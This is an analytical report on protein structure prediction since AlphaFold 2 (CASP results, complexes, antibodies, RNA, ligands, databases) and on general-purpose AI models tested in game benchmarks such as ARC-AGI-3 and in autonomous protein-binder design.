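The CASP organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, write that CASP14 showed the problem of computing protein structures from sequences to be solved, "at least for single, ordered, proteins". They also call AlphaFold 2 "an almost complete solution". They judged predictions by how well they agreed with experiment. Earlier contests suggested that laboratory errors limit even an excellent prediction to a score of about 90, and predictions for about two thirds of the 2020 targets exceeded that.

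AlphaFold's success at CASP14 in 2020 was with single, ordered proteins. Complexes of several proteins carry out many of the cell's functions, and the organisers found little progress on them that year. CASP15 and AlphaFold 3 later tested how well the same methods worked on complexes. Some proteins, or parts of proteins, are not ordered, meaning they have no fixed shape. Many others switch between shapes. One target in 2020, a transporter called LmrP, can open towards the inside or the outside of the cell. DeepMind ranked the inward-facing form first, but the laboratory had measured the outward-facing form, which a bound molecule was holding open. Later measurements suggested that the inward-facing prediction was also correct.

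Critics also objected that AlphaFold 2 relies on an alignment of related sequences, whereas a real protein folds without one. The organisers answered that, for the hardest targets, its accuracy no longer fell when there were fewer related sequences. But the contest had only a small number of proteins with few related sequences, and in DeepMind's own larger test, accuracy dropped substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences. The objection therefore holds for proteins with few known relatives, and it matters most for newly designed proteins, which may have none.

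Another objection was that "protein folding" properly means the process by which the chain reaches its shape, and AlphaFold 2 predicts only the end point. The intermediate structures in its network are steps in a calculation, and nobody has shown that a real chain passes through them. The organisers reply that a protein does not need a special path to its final shape, because its energy falls steadily as it folds. That may explain why one can predict the structure without the process, but it does not describe the process.

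The organisers concede that AlphaFold 2 has not learned physics in the usual sense. In two difficult targets, it correctly predicted the shape of the site that holds a zinc atom, although the calculation contained no zinc. A simulation of physical forces would have needed the zinc to hold the site together. AlphaFold 2 had learned what structures in the archive look like, including the effects of things missing from its input. Those structures differ slightly from proteins in a living cell because crystals can distort the proteins. *DeepMind and CASP14*, a comment from the International Union of Crystallography, adds that very low temperatures during measurement can change the details.

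AlQuraishi defended "solved" in a narrower sense. He argued that before 2020 nobody knew whether accurate prediction was five years away or fifty, and that afterwards most of the remaining problems, including complexes, needed effort more than discovery. He made an exception for the folding process itself. His definition is reasonable for a scientist choosing what to work on next, but a biologist studying one protein can't use it to judge whether the prediction for that protein is accurate. Five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions at CASP14 scored below 70.

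## What later tests showed about protein prediction

AlphaFold 2's result for single proteins held up in later contests, and the same methods brought a large gain for protein complexes in 2022. Antibodies, RNA and drug-like molecules proved much harder. After the 2024 contest, CASP (2026) described a "performance plateau", and the organisers focused the 2026 contest on cases that programs still get wrong.

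### Single proteins

DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, but most of the leading groups built on its program. "Everyone is using AlphaFold," the computational biologist Yang Zhang says in Nature's *After AlphaFold*. No group dominated as DeepMind had in 2020. The assessors also stopped separately scoring proteins that had no relative with a measured structure, because AlphaFold 2 had made the distinction much less important.

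*CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that every target's overall fold was predicted in 2024 and calls this part of the problem "nearly solved". The remaining errors were mostly in shortened chains, irregular stretches and regions that change shape when another chain binds. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report no significant change in accuracy for single proteins since 2022. They think most predictions already agree with the laboratory structures about as well as the errors in those structures allow, so the flat scores probably reflect the limits of the test.

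Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) also see barely any room for improvement in predicting the backbone, but add that the effects of mutations remain hard to model. Changing one amino acid can cause disease while leaving the fold almost intact. A program could therefore score 95 on GDT_TS and still not help a doctor determine whether a patient's mutation is harmful.

The objection about proteins with few known relatives still stands. CASP's list of "critical weaknesses" for 2026 includes proteins from viruses and parasites, for which evolutionary information is often weak, as well as membrane proteins and very large proteins.

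### Complexes

To predict the structure of a protein complex, a program has to work out the shape of each chain and how the chains fit together. It may also have to work out the stoichiometry, which is the number of copies of each chain. In 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 trained on complexes, and other groups used it widely at CASP15. In CAPRI, a partner contest for complexes, groups produced high-quality predictions for about 40% of targets in 2022, compared with 8% two years earlier. They improved on the standard AlphaFold-Multimer prediction in only a little over a third of cases, so much of the gain came from DeepMind's model.

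Progress then slowed. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* describes the overall improvement from 2022 to 2024 as moderate and reports that even the leading groups in 2024 reached high accuracy on only slightly more than half of the complexes. "Moderate" may overstate the improvement, because the large complexes in 2024 were generally smaller than those in the previous contest, according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*.

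Most groups in 2024 used AlphaFold-Multimer or its successor, AlphaFold 3. The best groups improved on the standard results by refining the sequence alignments, predicting parts of chains separately and generating huge numbers of candidate structures. If one candidate in 50 is right, a group that generates 100 independent candidates has an 87% chance of getting at least one right answer, but it still has to recognise it. Even the leaders were weak at this. The MULTICOM entries and KiharaLab ranked highest when assessors counted each group's best candidate, but their lead shrank when assessors counted only each group's first choice.

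The ranking of the groups also depends on how missing predictions are scored. CASP's *Multimer Predictions Analysis* adds up z-scores in two ways. One counts a missing target as −2, and the other counts both missing targets and below-average predictions as zero.

| Entry | Complexes predicted | Total, missing = −2 | Rank | Total, missing = 0 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KiharaLab | 37 | 15.4 | 1 | 20.1 | 2 |
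| Yang-Multimer | 37 | 14.5 | 2 | 19.5 | 3 |
| AF3-server | 37 | 9.9 | 10 | 17.1 | 9 |
| kozakovvajda | 34 | 9.4 | 11 | 20.6 | 1 |
| ColabFold baseline | 36 | −7.5 | 47 | 9.1 | 52 |

The kozakovvajda group ranks 11th by one count and first by the other because it skipped three targets. AF3-server, an entry based on AlphaFold 3, finished in the top ten by both counts, well ahead of the baseline, which ran the older AlphaFold with standard settings. Anyone with access to AlphaFold 3 could therefore close most of the gap with the leaders without their expertise.

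In CASP16, groups first predicted complexes without knowing the stoichiometry (how many copies of each chain a complex contains), and then again after the organisers revealed it. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* reports that this information almost always improved the predictions significantly, and advises users to measure the stoichiometry in a laboratory when they can. A biologist with a newly discovered complex may not know it, so contest scores that assume it somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

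### Antibodies and other immune proteins

Antibodies are hard to predict because AlphaFold relies heavily on matching mutations in related sequences. Two proteins that have worked together for millions of years have often built up such mutations. The body can produce a new antibody within weeks, so it has no such shared history with its target.

The preprint of *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the complexes in 2024 were very difficult, especially those of antibodies with their targets, and that each group predicted only about a quarter of these correctly. The exception was the group kozakovvajda, which succeeded on over 60% of the antibody targets. It combined machine learning with docking, an older approach that tries many ways of fitting two structures together and scores each one. It did not use AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3 as its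 main tool. This is good evidence that the plateau was partly a limit of AlphaFold's approach and that other methods could get past it.

However, CASP includes few antibodies, so one or two targets can change a success rate considerably. CAMEO, a benchmark that tests prediction servers continuously, offers a larger sample. *Beyond Single Chains* counts 3,402 CAMEO complexes of medium or high difficulty, including 866 with antibodies.

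Companies have since claimed much better results. In November 2026 Geodesic Intelligence said that its NovaAtom-Lite model had succeeded on 79% of its antibody tests, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3, according to DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ*. Geodesic ran this comparison itself. Typical groups at CASP, many of them using AlphaFold 3, succeeded on only a quarter of the difficult targets, so the two tests clearly differ in difficulty or in what counts as success. The 79% therefore does not show how NovaAtom-Lite would do at CASP.

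T-cell receptors, which immune cells use to recognise fragments of viruses and bacteria, pose a similar problem. Researchers at the Translational Genomics Research Institute in Arizona found that AlphaFold 3 modelled receptors bound to fragments well enough to predict recognition, according to UA.News' *Researchers used AlphaFold3 to predict T-cell antigen recognition*. The test included eight previously uncharacterised pairings with fragments from the tuberculosis bacterium. Eight pairings are too few to show that the approach works generally, and the researchers say it needs further validation.

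### RNA

RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, and like a protein it can fold into a definite shape. CASP15 had 12 RNA targets and 25 research groups. Interest has grown quickly since. Partway through the 2026 season, CASP (2026) had released 35 RNA targets, and 103 groups had submitted predictions.

Interest in predicting RNA structure has grown faster than the accuracy of the predictions. The CASP organisers reject claims that deep learning has solved the problem. They say that deep learning usually did no better than older methods in CASP16 and a later Kaggle competition, and that both approaches fail badly when no related structure is available. Some of the same groups had done very well on proteins with much the same techniques. The difference is probably due in large part to a shortage of training data, because laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures.

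### AlphaFold 3 and small molecules

AlphaFold 2 built a structure by moving whole amino acids into place, a method that does not work for drug molecules or metal ions. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in May 2024, predicts the positions of individual atoms, so it can model proteins together with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions.

AlphaFold 3 predicts structures with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, DeepMind added random noise to the measured positions of the atoms, and the network learned to remove it. To predict a new structure, the program starts with a random cloud of atoms and removes noise step by step, using what it has inferred from the sequences about which parts lie close together. A different random start can give a different structure, which is one reason generating many candidates helps.

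Most drugs are small molecules (ligands) that bind to a protein, so accurate predictions of how they bind would be valuable. In CASP16, deep learning predictions of these protein-ligand complexes often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially where there was little similar data to learn from. A program may place a new molecule correctly because it has learned how molecules and proteins interact, or because the archive already contains a similar molecule in the same pocket of a related protein.

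A test on structures published after the program's training does not separate these explanations, because a new structure can closely resemble an old one. The average score therefore depends on how many targets are familiar. Suppose a program succeeds on 60% of familiar targets and 15% of unfamiliar ones. If 80 of 100 targets are familiar, it scores 51%. If only 20 are familiar, the same program scores 24%. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* describes a bias towards published results. CASP prevents this bias by keeping the answers secret, but a secret structure can still resemble a known one. For 2026, CASP asked laboratories for RNA and immune complexes unrelated to known structures, and for small molecules with new chemistry.

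Relying on resemblance can be acceptable for a company that makes small changes to a known drug, because the company usually works with familiar targets. The reliance becomes a problem when someone uses the average score to predict how the program will do on a protein that nobody has studied.

### OpenFold3 and the drug companies' private data

DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's weights (the numbers that define the trained network) confidential. It now lets scientists download them for some non-commercial uses, at its own discretion. According to Understanding AI, a DeepMind executive told Nature that the company had to balance access against the commercial interests of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. Drug companies that did not want to depend on Google helped fund an open alternative, OpenFold3.

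In September 2026 a consortium of these companies showed how much additional data could help. Public archives hold more than 200,000 structures, but perhaps only about 10,000 show a protein with a drug-like molecule, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda had 20,167 relevant structures of their own. Each company continued training OpenFold3 on its own structures, using its own computers, and shared only the resulting changes to the model's weights.

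The researchers then tested the model on 1,056 complexes of proteins with small molecules. The original OpenFold3 made highly accurate predictions for about a third of them, and Boltz-2, a rival open model, did so for about 40%. The version with private training data was highly accurate for more than half. It also did better than the versions each company had trained on its own data alone.

The architecture of OpenFold3 did not change, so the extra data must explain the gain. This makes the plateau of 2024 look less like a permanent limit, at least for small molecules. But the result does not show that the model became better at unfamiliar targets, because drug companies often measure the same protein many times with slightly different molecules, and 20,167 extra examples would give many new targets a close match. Sorting the test complexes by their similarity to the private training data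 would show whether the model improved on unfamiliar ones. Independent researchers cannot freely test the model, and the study has not gone through peer review.

AlQuraishi, who co-founded OpenFold, calls access to the companies' data a turning point, according to IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, which cites Nature as its source. The article also describes OpenBind, a project with British government funding that plans to publish thousands of new structures. Public data on that scale would let outsiders repeat the experiment.

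### First reports from CASP17

CASP scheduled the release of its 2026 scores for the day before its conference in Rome, with a full account to follow in a scientific journal. An early report comes from one of the winning teams, a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. Mao and Yang (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article from China's state news agency Xinhua, that the team took first place in several categories, including single proteins, stoichiometry, immune complexes and complexes overall.

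The team's EnsembleFold system gathers extra evolutionary data, runs several prediction programs in parallel on a supercomputer and selects the best of their candidates. The system extends the methods that won in 2024. The reported first places do not include small molecules or RNA structures.

A first-place finish doesn't show whether accuracy improved, because some group finishes first even if every group does badly. Average scores in 2026 will also be hard to compare with those of 2024, because the organisers chose targets by the rule of thumb that a structure AlphaFold 3 predicts well is probably too easy for CASP. Scores could fall even if the programs have improved, and they will understate how well the programs do on the proteins that most biologists study.

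### From contests to databases

The free AlphaFold database contains more than 200 million predicted protein structures, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories have measured. In 2026 DeepMind, NVIDIA, the European Bioinformatics Institute and a team in Seoul began adding protein complexes. According to The Scientist, they predicted almost 31 million and released 1.8 million (about 6%) that they considered high-confidence. The rest had low confidence or were still under analysis.

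All 1.8 million are pairs of identical proteins, which are much easier to list than pairs of different ones. An organism with 20,000 proteins has 20,000 possible pairs of identical proteins and about 200 million possible pairs of different ones. NVIDIA's *How to Accelerate Protein Structure Prediction at Proteome-Scale* names this huge number of combinations as one of the main obstacles.

In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted protein structures. It made the predictions with ESMFold2, a specialised model built on a protein language model, which learned patterns from billions of protein sequences. Biohub says that ESMFold2 predicts complexes better than AlphaFold 3, but it did not compare the model directly with some strong open rivals (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands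 on Alphafold's efforts*). Martin Steinegger, who leads the Seoul team, asked how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones, because the first ESMFold was not especially good at them. That weakness would matter most for proteins from poorly known microbes in soil and seawater, which make up many of the atlas's new entries. General-purpose models do not yet compete at this task, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* lists complete structures as a weak point.

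### Effects on research and medicine

AlphaFold changed how biologists work. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) calls it the biggest AI breakthrough in science to date, and AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Biologists who once needed months of laboratory work for a first look at a protein's structure can now often get one in minutes. The programs also estimate their own errors, and CASP has found these estimates consistently reliable, so biologists can usually tell which parts of a prediction to trust.

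AlphaFold's effect on the amount of research is harder to measure than its popularity. Laboratories that adopted it early may have been more productive anyway, so simply comparing users with non-users could exaggerate the benefit. A better comparison would follow similar laboratories before and after 2021, some studying proteins whose structures were already known and others studying proteins whose structures were not. AlphaFold gave the first group little new information, so if the second group's output grew more, the difference would be easier to credit to AlphaFold.

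One argument that structure prediction will have a large effect on medicine is that it gives researchers more targets to work on. They can look for a binding site on a protein whose structure nobody has managed to measure, and they can now also design new proteins to fit it. Biohub's team used ESMFold2 to design antibodies and other proteins against targets in cancer and immune disease, and a high proportion worked as predicted in laboratory tests. Drug companies have also spent money on OpenFold, which suggests they see some use in structure prediction.

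Sceptics reply that missing structures seldom held back drug development. The OpenFold3 study supports them, because five companies already had more than 20,000 relevant structures in their archives. A structure also does not show whether blocking a protein will help patients or what else the drug will do in the body, and researchers answer those questions in slow, expensive trials. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and the team spends one of those years obtaining structures, instant, perfect predictions would shorten the work by only about 8%.

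Better predictions could matter more by improving the choice of molecules. If 10 in 100 candidates now succeed in trials and better choices raised that to 12, the same number of trials would produce a fifth more drugs. Laboratory binding tests like Biohub's cannot show whether this is happening, because a protein can bind its target and still not help patients. The evidence for AlphaFold's effect on basic biology is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its effect on medicine, and only success rates in clinical trials can provide the missing evidence.

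## General-purpose models in game environments

Developers built Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaStar to play particular games. Since 2025, developers have also used games to test whether general-purpose models can learn a game as they play it. AlphaZero's network changed as it practised, but a general-purpose model's network usually stays fixed during play, so the model can learn only by keeping track of what has happened and drawing conclusions from it.

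### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small, original puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Players are not told the rules or the goal. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to submit a move.

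The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the designers tried to stop prior knowledge from helping. They used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and avoided conventions such as green for "go". They rejected games too similar to existing ones, and required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to teach the basic moves, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games are turn-based, so the complaints about AlphaStar's speed do not apply.

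There are 25 public games and two private sets of 55 games each. Official scores come from one of the private sets, which ARC Prize calls semi-private because it has to send those games to companies' servers to test their models. ARC Prize doesn't count scores on the public games as evidence of progress, because those games are easier and developers can study them.

### How the scoring works

A model scores points for finishing a level and for using few actions:

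level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median for people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. ARC Prize stops the attempt at five times the baseline, where a win would score 4%. A model gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline, but this can't make up for unfinished levels.

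Later levels carry more weight. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and total 21, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or 29%. Thinking between moves does not lower the score.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person would score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered including it if at least two finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored about 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a reason to want a low human figure, but one would expect a figure well below 100% given ARC Prize's own rule for choosing games.

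### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

At the release, the best general-purpose model scored 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision. In a 2025 preview contest, a specialised program had scored 12.58% on three hidden games, using a small network to predict which actions would change the picture. It mostly searched widely and relied on chance to find a winning combination, so its score is weak evidence that it understood the games.

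General-purpose models then improved very quickly.

| Tested in 2026 | Model | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a slight change in test conditions, with new instructions that invited models to write notes for later turns. ARC Prize did not retest six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with these instructions, so they were not enough to produce the later scores by themselves.

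The results in the last two rows also came from different settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that there was only time to test that model at "High" reasoning effort, while Astra's 62.7% came from its maximum setting. Astra scored 54.8% at its "high" setting, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with 30.16%, although the two companies may define "high" differently.

The squared formula makes the improvement look more sudden than it was. A model that finishes every level but needs four times as many actions as the baseline scores 6%. Halving its actions raises the score to 25%, and halving them again raises it to 100%.

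The way the models played also changed. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need far more exploration than a person. It reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that frontier models instead tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people do. A score of 30% therefore usually means that a model played some games well and failed at others.

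Astra's notes are the best evidence that it learned rules instead of stumbling on solutions. During play it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and what it intended to do next. In one game, its plan for moving two mechanisms, which it identified by their colour numbers, included "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Opus 5 had already begun to do something similar. It translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

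### The same model with a better memory

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness adds memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long conversations (compaction). Neither feature gives the model any information about the games.

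OpenAI had complained in July that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model could still see its earlier moves and short notes, but the test dropped the oldest text once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allowed about 42 frames. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

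The effect on Astra was even clearer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

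TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and no adapter. This suggests that much of what had looked like poor reasoning was due to poor memory.

One odd result in the Standard column supports this explanation. Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. At low effort, some of that thinking would be private and disappear after each move. The scores don't show how much of the adapter's benefit came from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction.

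### Which score to use

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like comparison because every company's model faces the same interface. In a July reply to OpenAI, it said it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. This position has some merit, because a model can still remember things under the Standard harness but has to decide what to write down, which is a useful skill to measure.

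ARC Prize also found reason to distrust custom harnesses in its early tests. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had developed the harness on three of the public games, and it helped only where its strategy fit. In the extreme case, the score comes entirely from the people who wrote the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a "Human Intelligence Harness", with as much human knowledge as possible built in, at 95.3% on the public games.

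This objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter. Keeping a model's reasoning and summarising a long conversation are useful for almost any long task, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI trained its models to work this way, so an interface without those features may put them at a disadvantage even though every model uses the same one. The adapter score is therefore the relevant one for judging what Astra can do for a customer or could do in a dangerous setting.

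The Standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models. Many news reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different tests. TNW admits that its launch coverage did this too. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them separately.

Results since Astra's release also suggest that its lead over Opus 5 depends heavily on the harness. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by Strands Agents, reports that Opus 5 achieved that score with a harness that let it search a log of the game, write programs and check the results. The score presumably comes from the easier public games, since ARC Prize controls the private ones, and Strands Agents has an interest in promoting its software for AI agents. Even so, the score is far above Opus 5's 30.16% in the official test.

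### Is the benchmark saturated?

OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. At the press conference, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created, "and I think it might be about this model" (quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).

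ARC Prize agrees that Astra's result is a major milestone, but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, the same action always has the same effect, and each has a definite goal, so they leave out much of what makes real situations difficult.

With the adapter, scores on the games can no longer be used to tell whether another model is better than Astra. Astra's maximum-effort run used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Under the Standard harness, Astra is still 37 points short of the maximum score. Whether the benchmark is saturated therefore depends on the harness, and neither result is enough to determine whether Astra is AGI.

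The comparison with people also leaves out cost. Astra needs less experience than most people to learn one of these games, but running it costs much more than paying a person to play. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each game they completed.

A more serious doubt is whether Astra was new to this kind of game. A company can generate many similar games and train a model on them, and outside testers can't inspect the training data. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour codes for ARC puzzles without being given them. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize made the private games quite different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but not impossible.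 There is no public evidence that OpenAI prepared Astra this way.

### Chess and poker

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for AI competitions, opened Game Arena, where general-purpose models play each other. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess tournament, beating every opponent 4–0, including xAI's Grok 4 in the final (Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*).

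The language models played chess poorly compared with chess programs. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes an announcement that language models played games "not very well atm". The models read and wrote moves as text, with no tools and no check that their moves were legal. Deep Blue stored the position of every piece, but a language model has to work out the position from the text. The test therefore measures memory as well as planning. It is a weak test of learning because the models' training data already included the rules and a great deal of writing about chess.

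Stockfish has passed 3,700 Elo, as Chessdom notes, but that rating can't be compared with o3's because Game Arena rates language models in a separate pool. Game Arena's ratings are also rough. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred games for each pair of models, while the organisers later spoke of more than 40. In 40 games between equal players, chance could easily produce an apparent gap of 50 points. The 2026 models may play much better than o3 did, but a higher place in this ranking wouldn't show how close they are to Stockfish.

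In February 2026 Google added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify the liars among them, to Game Arena. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says that poker tests how well models handle risk and hidden cards and adapt to an opponent's style. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Specialised programs beat professionals at the same two-player form of poker in 2017, but ranking first among language models does not show that Gemini could do the same.

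### Pokémon and other long games

Pokémon tests memory over a much longer period, because the player has to remember unfinished tasks for many hours while exploring a large world and training a team of creatures. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed *Pokémon FireRed* on a public stream, with a harness that gave it only images of the screen. The run shows that a general-purpose model can keep working towards a distant goal without getting permanently stuck. It is much weaker evidence about efficiency, because OpenAI does not report how many actions the model took, so the total cannot be compared with a human player's.

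GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI attributes the low score to the ARC harness, and its own experiment shows that the harness was part of the reason. Familiarity with the game probably mattered too. *FireRed* came out in 2004 and many guides to it are online, so a model may know where to go before it starts. These two results don't show how much each factor contributed.

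The researcher Ethan Mollick showed GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model can't have memorised a guide to that challenge, so it had to plan with the cards it was given. But this was a single success, and the game is a sequel, so much of what people had written about the first game would still have been useful.

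## General-purpose models on protein tasks

A general-purpose model can do well on a protein task by running specialised programs, by recalling data from training or looking them up in a database, or by working out the answer without either kind of help. Between August and December 2026, four results seemed to put GPT and Claude in competition with AlphaFold and related systems. The models had very different kinds of help in each, so the results support different claims about how general the models are.

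### Claude and the specialists' tools

On 18 August, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed binders, small proteins that attach to chosen target proteins. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview worked on 16 targets and delivered 30 designs per target in each run. One target clumped together in the tests and gave no usable results. For the other 15, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound their targets, with at least one success on 14 targets.

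The laboratory evidence is strong. Anthropic published the results itself, but two outside companies made and measured the proteins, and neither knew which model had designed each protein or how highly Claude had ranked it.

Before each run, Anthropic gave Claude the names of the targets, some basic facts about them, a library of papers and a prompt of about 16,000 words. Claude then read about each target, chose which part of its surface to aim for, installed publicly available design programs and decided how much to use each one. People approved access requests and restarted crashed sessions but took no part in the design decisions.

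Specialised models did most of the protein modelling. Ten generated protein shapes. SolubleMPNN, which picks amino acids to fit a given shape, produced the sequences for 1,133 of 1,315 designs, or 86%. Three others predicted how each design would attach to its target, and Claude had instructions to rank the designs by a score calculated from those predictions. Among the designs Claude ranked first, 49% bound to their targets, compared with 27% overall, but this is better evidence about the three predictors than about Claude.

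The runs also took a lot of computing. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives a limit of 12,500 H100-hours (hours on one Nvidia H100 chip) and a budget of $50,000 for a run on 14 targets.

| Model | Targets per run | Time limit | Maximum H100-hours per target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 14 | 48 hours | 893 | 22.6% |
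| Mythos Preview | 14 | 48 hours | 893 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 1 | 24 hours | 2,500 | 35.1% |

Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time, but those runs also had 2.8 times as much compute per target and included two targets that the joint runs did not. The difference therefore cannot be attributed entirely to working on targets separately.

Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that the advance was in directing specialised tools through ordinary language, and that Claude had not suddenly learned the physics of proteins. He thinks the prompt may be the most interesting part of the release. He guesses that only a couple of thousand people could have written it, because it collects working knowledge that protein designers usually pick up from colleagues and the methods sections of papers. He writes that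 a good laboratory could have got similar results a couple of years earlier, but that a newcomer may no longer need five years in the field to get them.

The record of which program made what supports Horsman, but it does not show how much of the 27% came from Claude's own choices. A simple script that ran the same programs in a fixed order, with the same targets and budget, would have been a useful comparison. A team of human experts would have been useful too, but the study had none, as Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* (2026) points out.

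The available comparisons are looser. Anthropic calculated a typical success rate of 10 to 15% from a public collection of designs. Biohub reports 36 to 88% for small binders designed with ESMFold2, one of the programs that Claude used. Success rates depend heavily on the target. Claude's ranged from 0 to 90%, and none of its 90 designs bound maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little for a binder to hold on to.

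Claude did much better than the entrants in an open competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 bound (31%), compared with 9 of the entrants' 245 (3.7%). Claude's best design also bound more than ten times as tightly as the winning entry when a laboratory tested them side by side. But entrants in an open competition vary in skill, and Diario TI reports that Claude had access to the results of four of the six competitions that Anthropic used for comparison.

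Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation on which several expert groups had failed, but the generally stronger Mythos Preview did not. Anthropic does not know why. Opus had 90 designs tested against this target and Mythos had 60, so luck may partly explain the difference.

### Predicting the next amino acid

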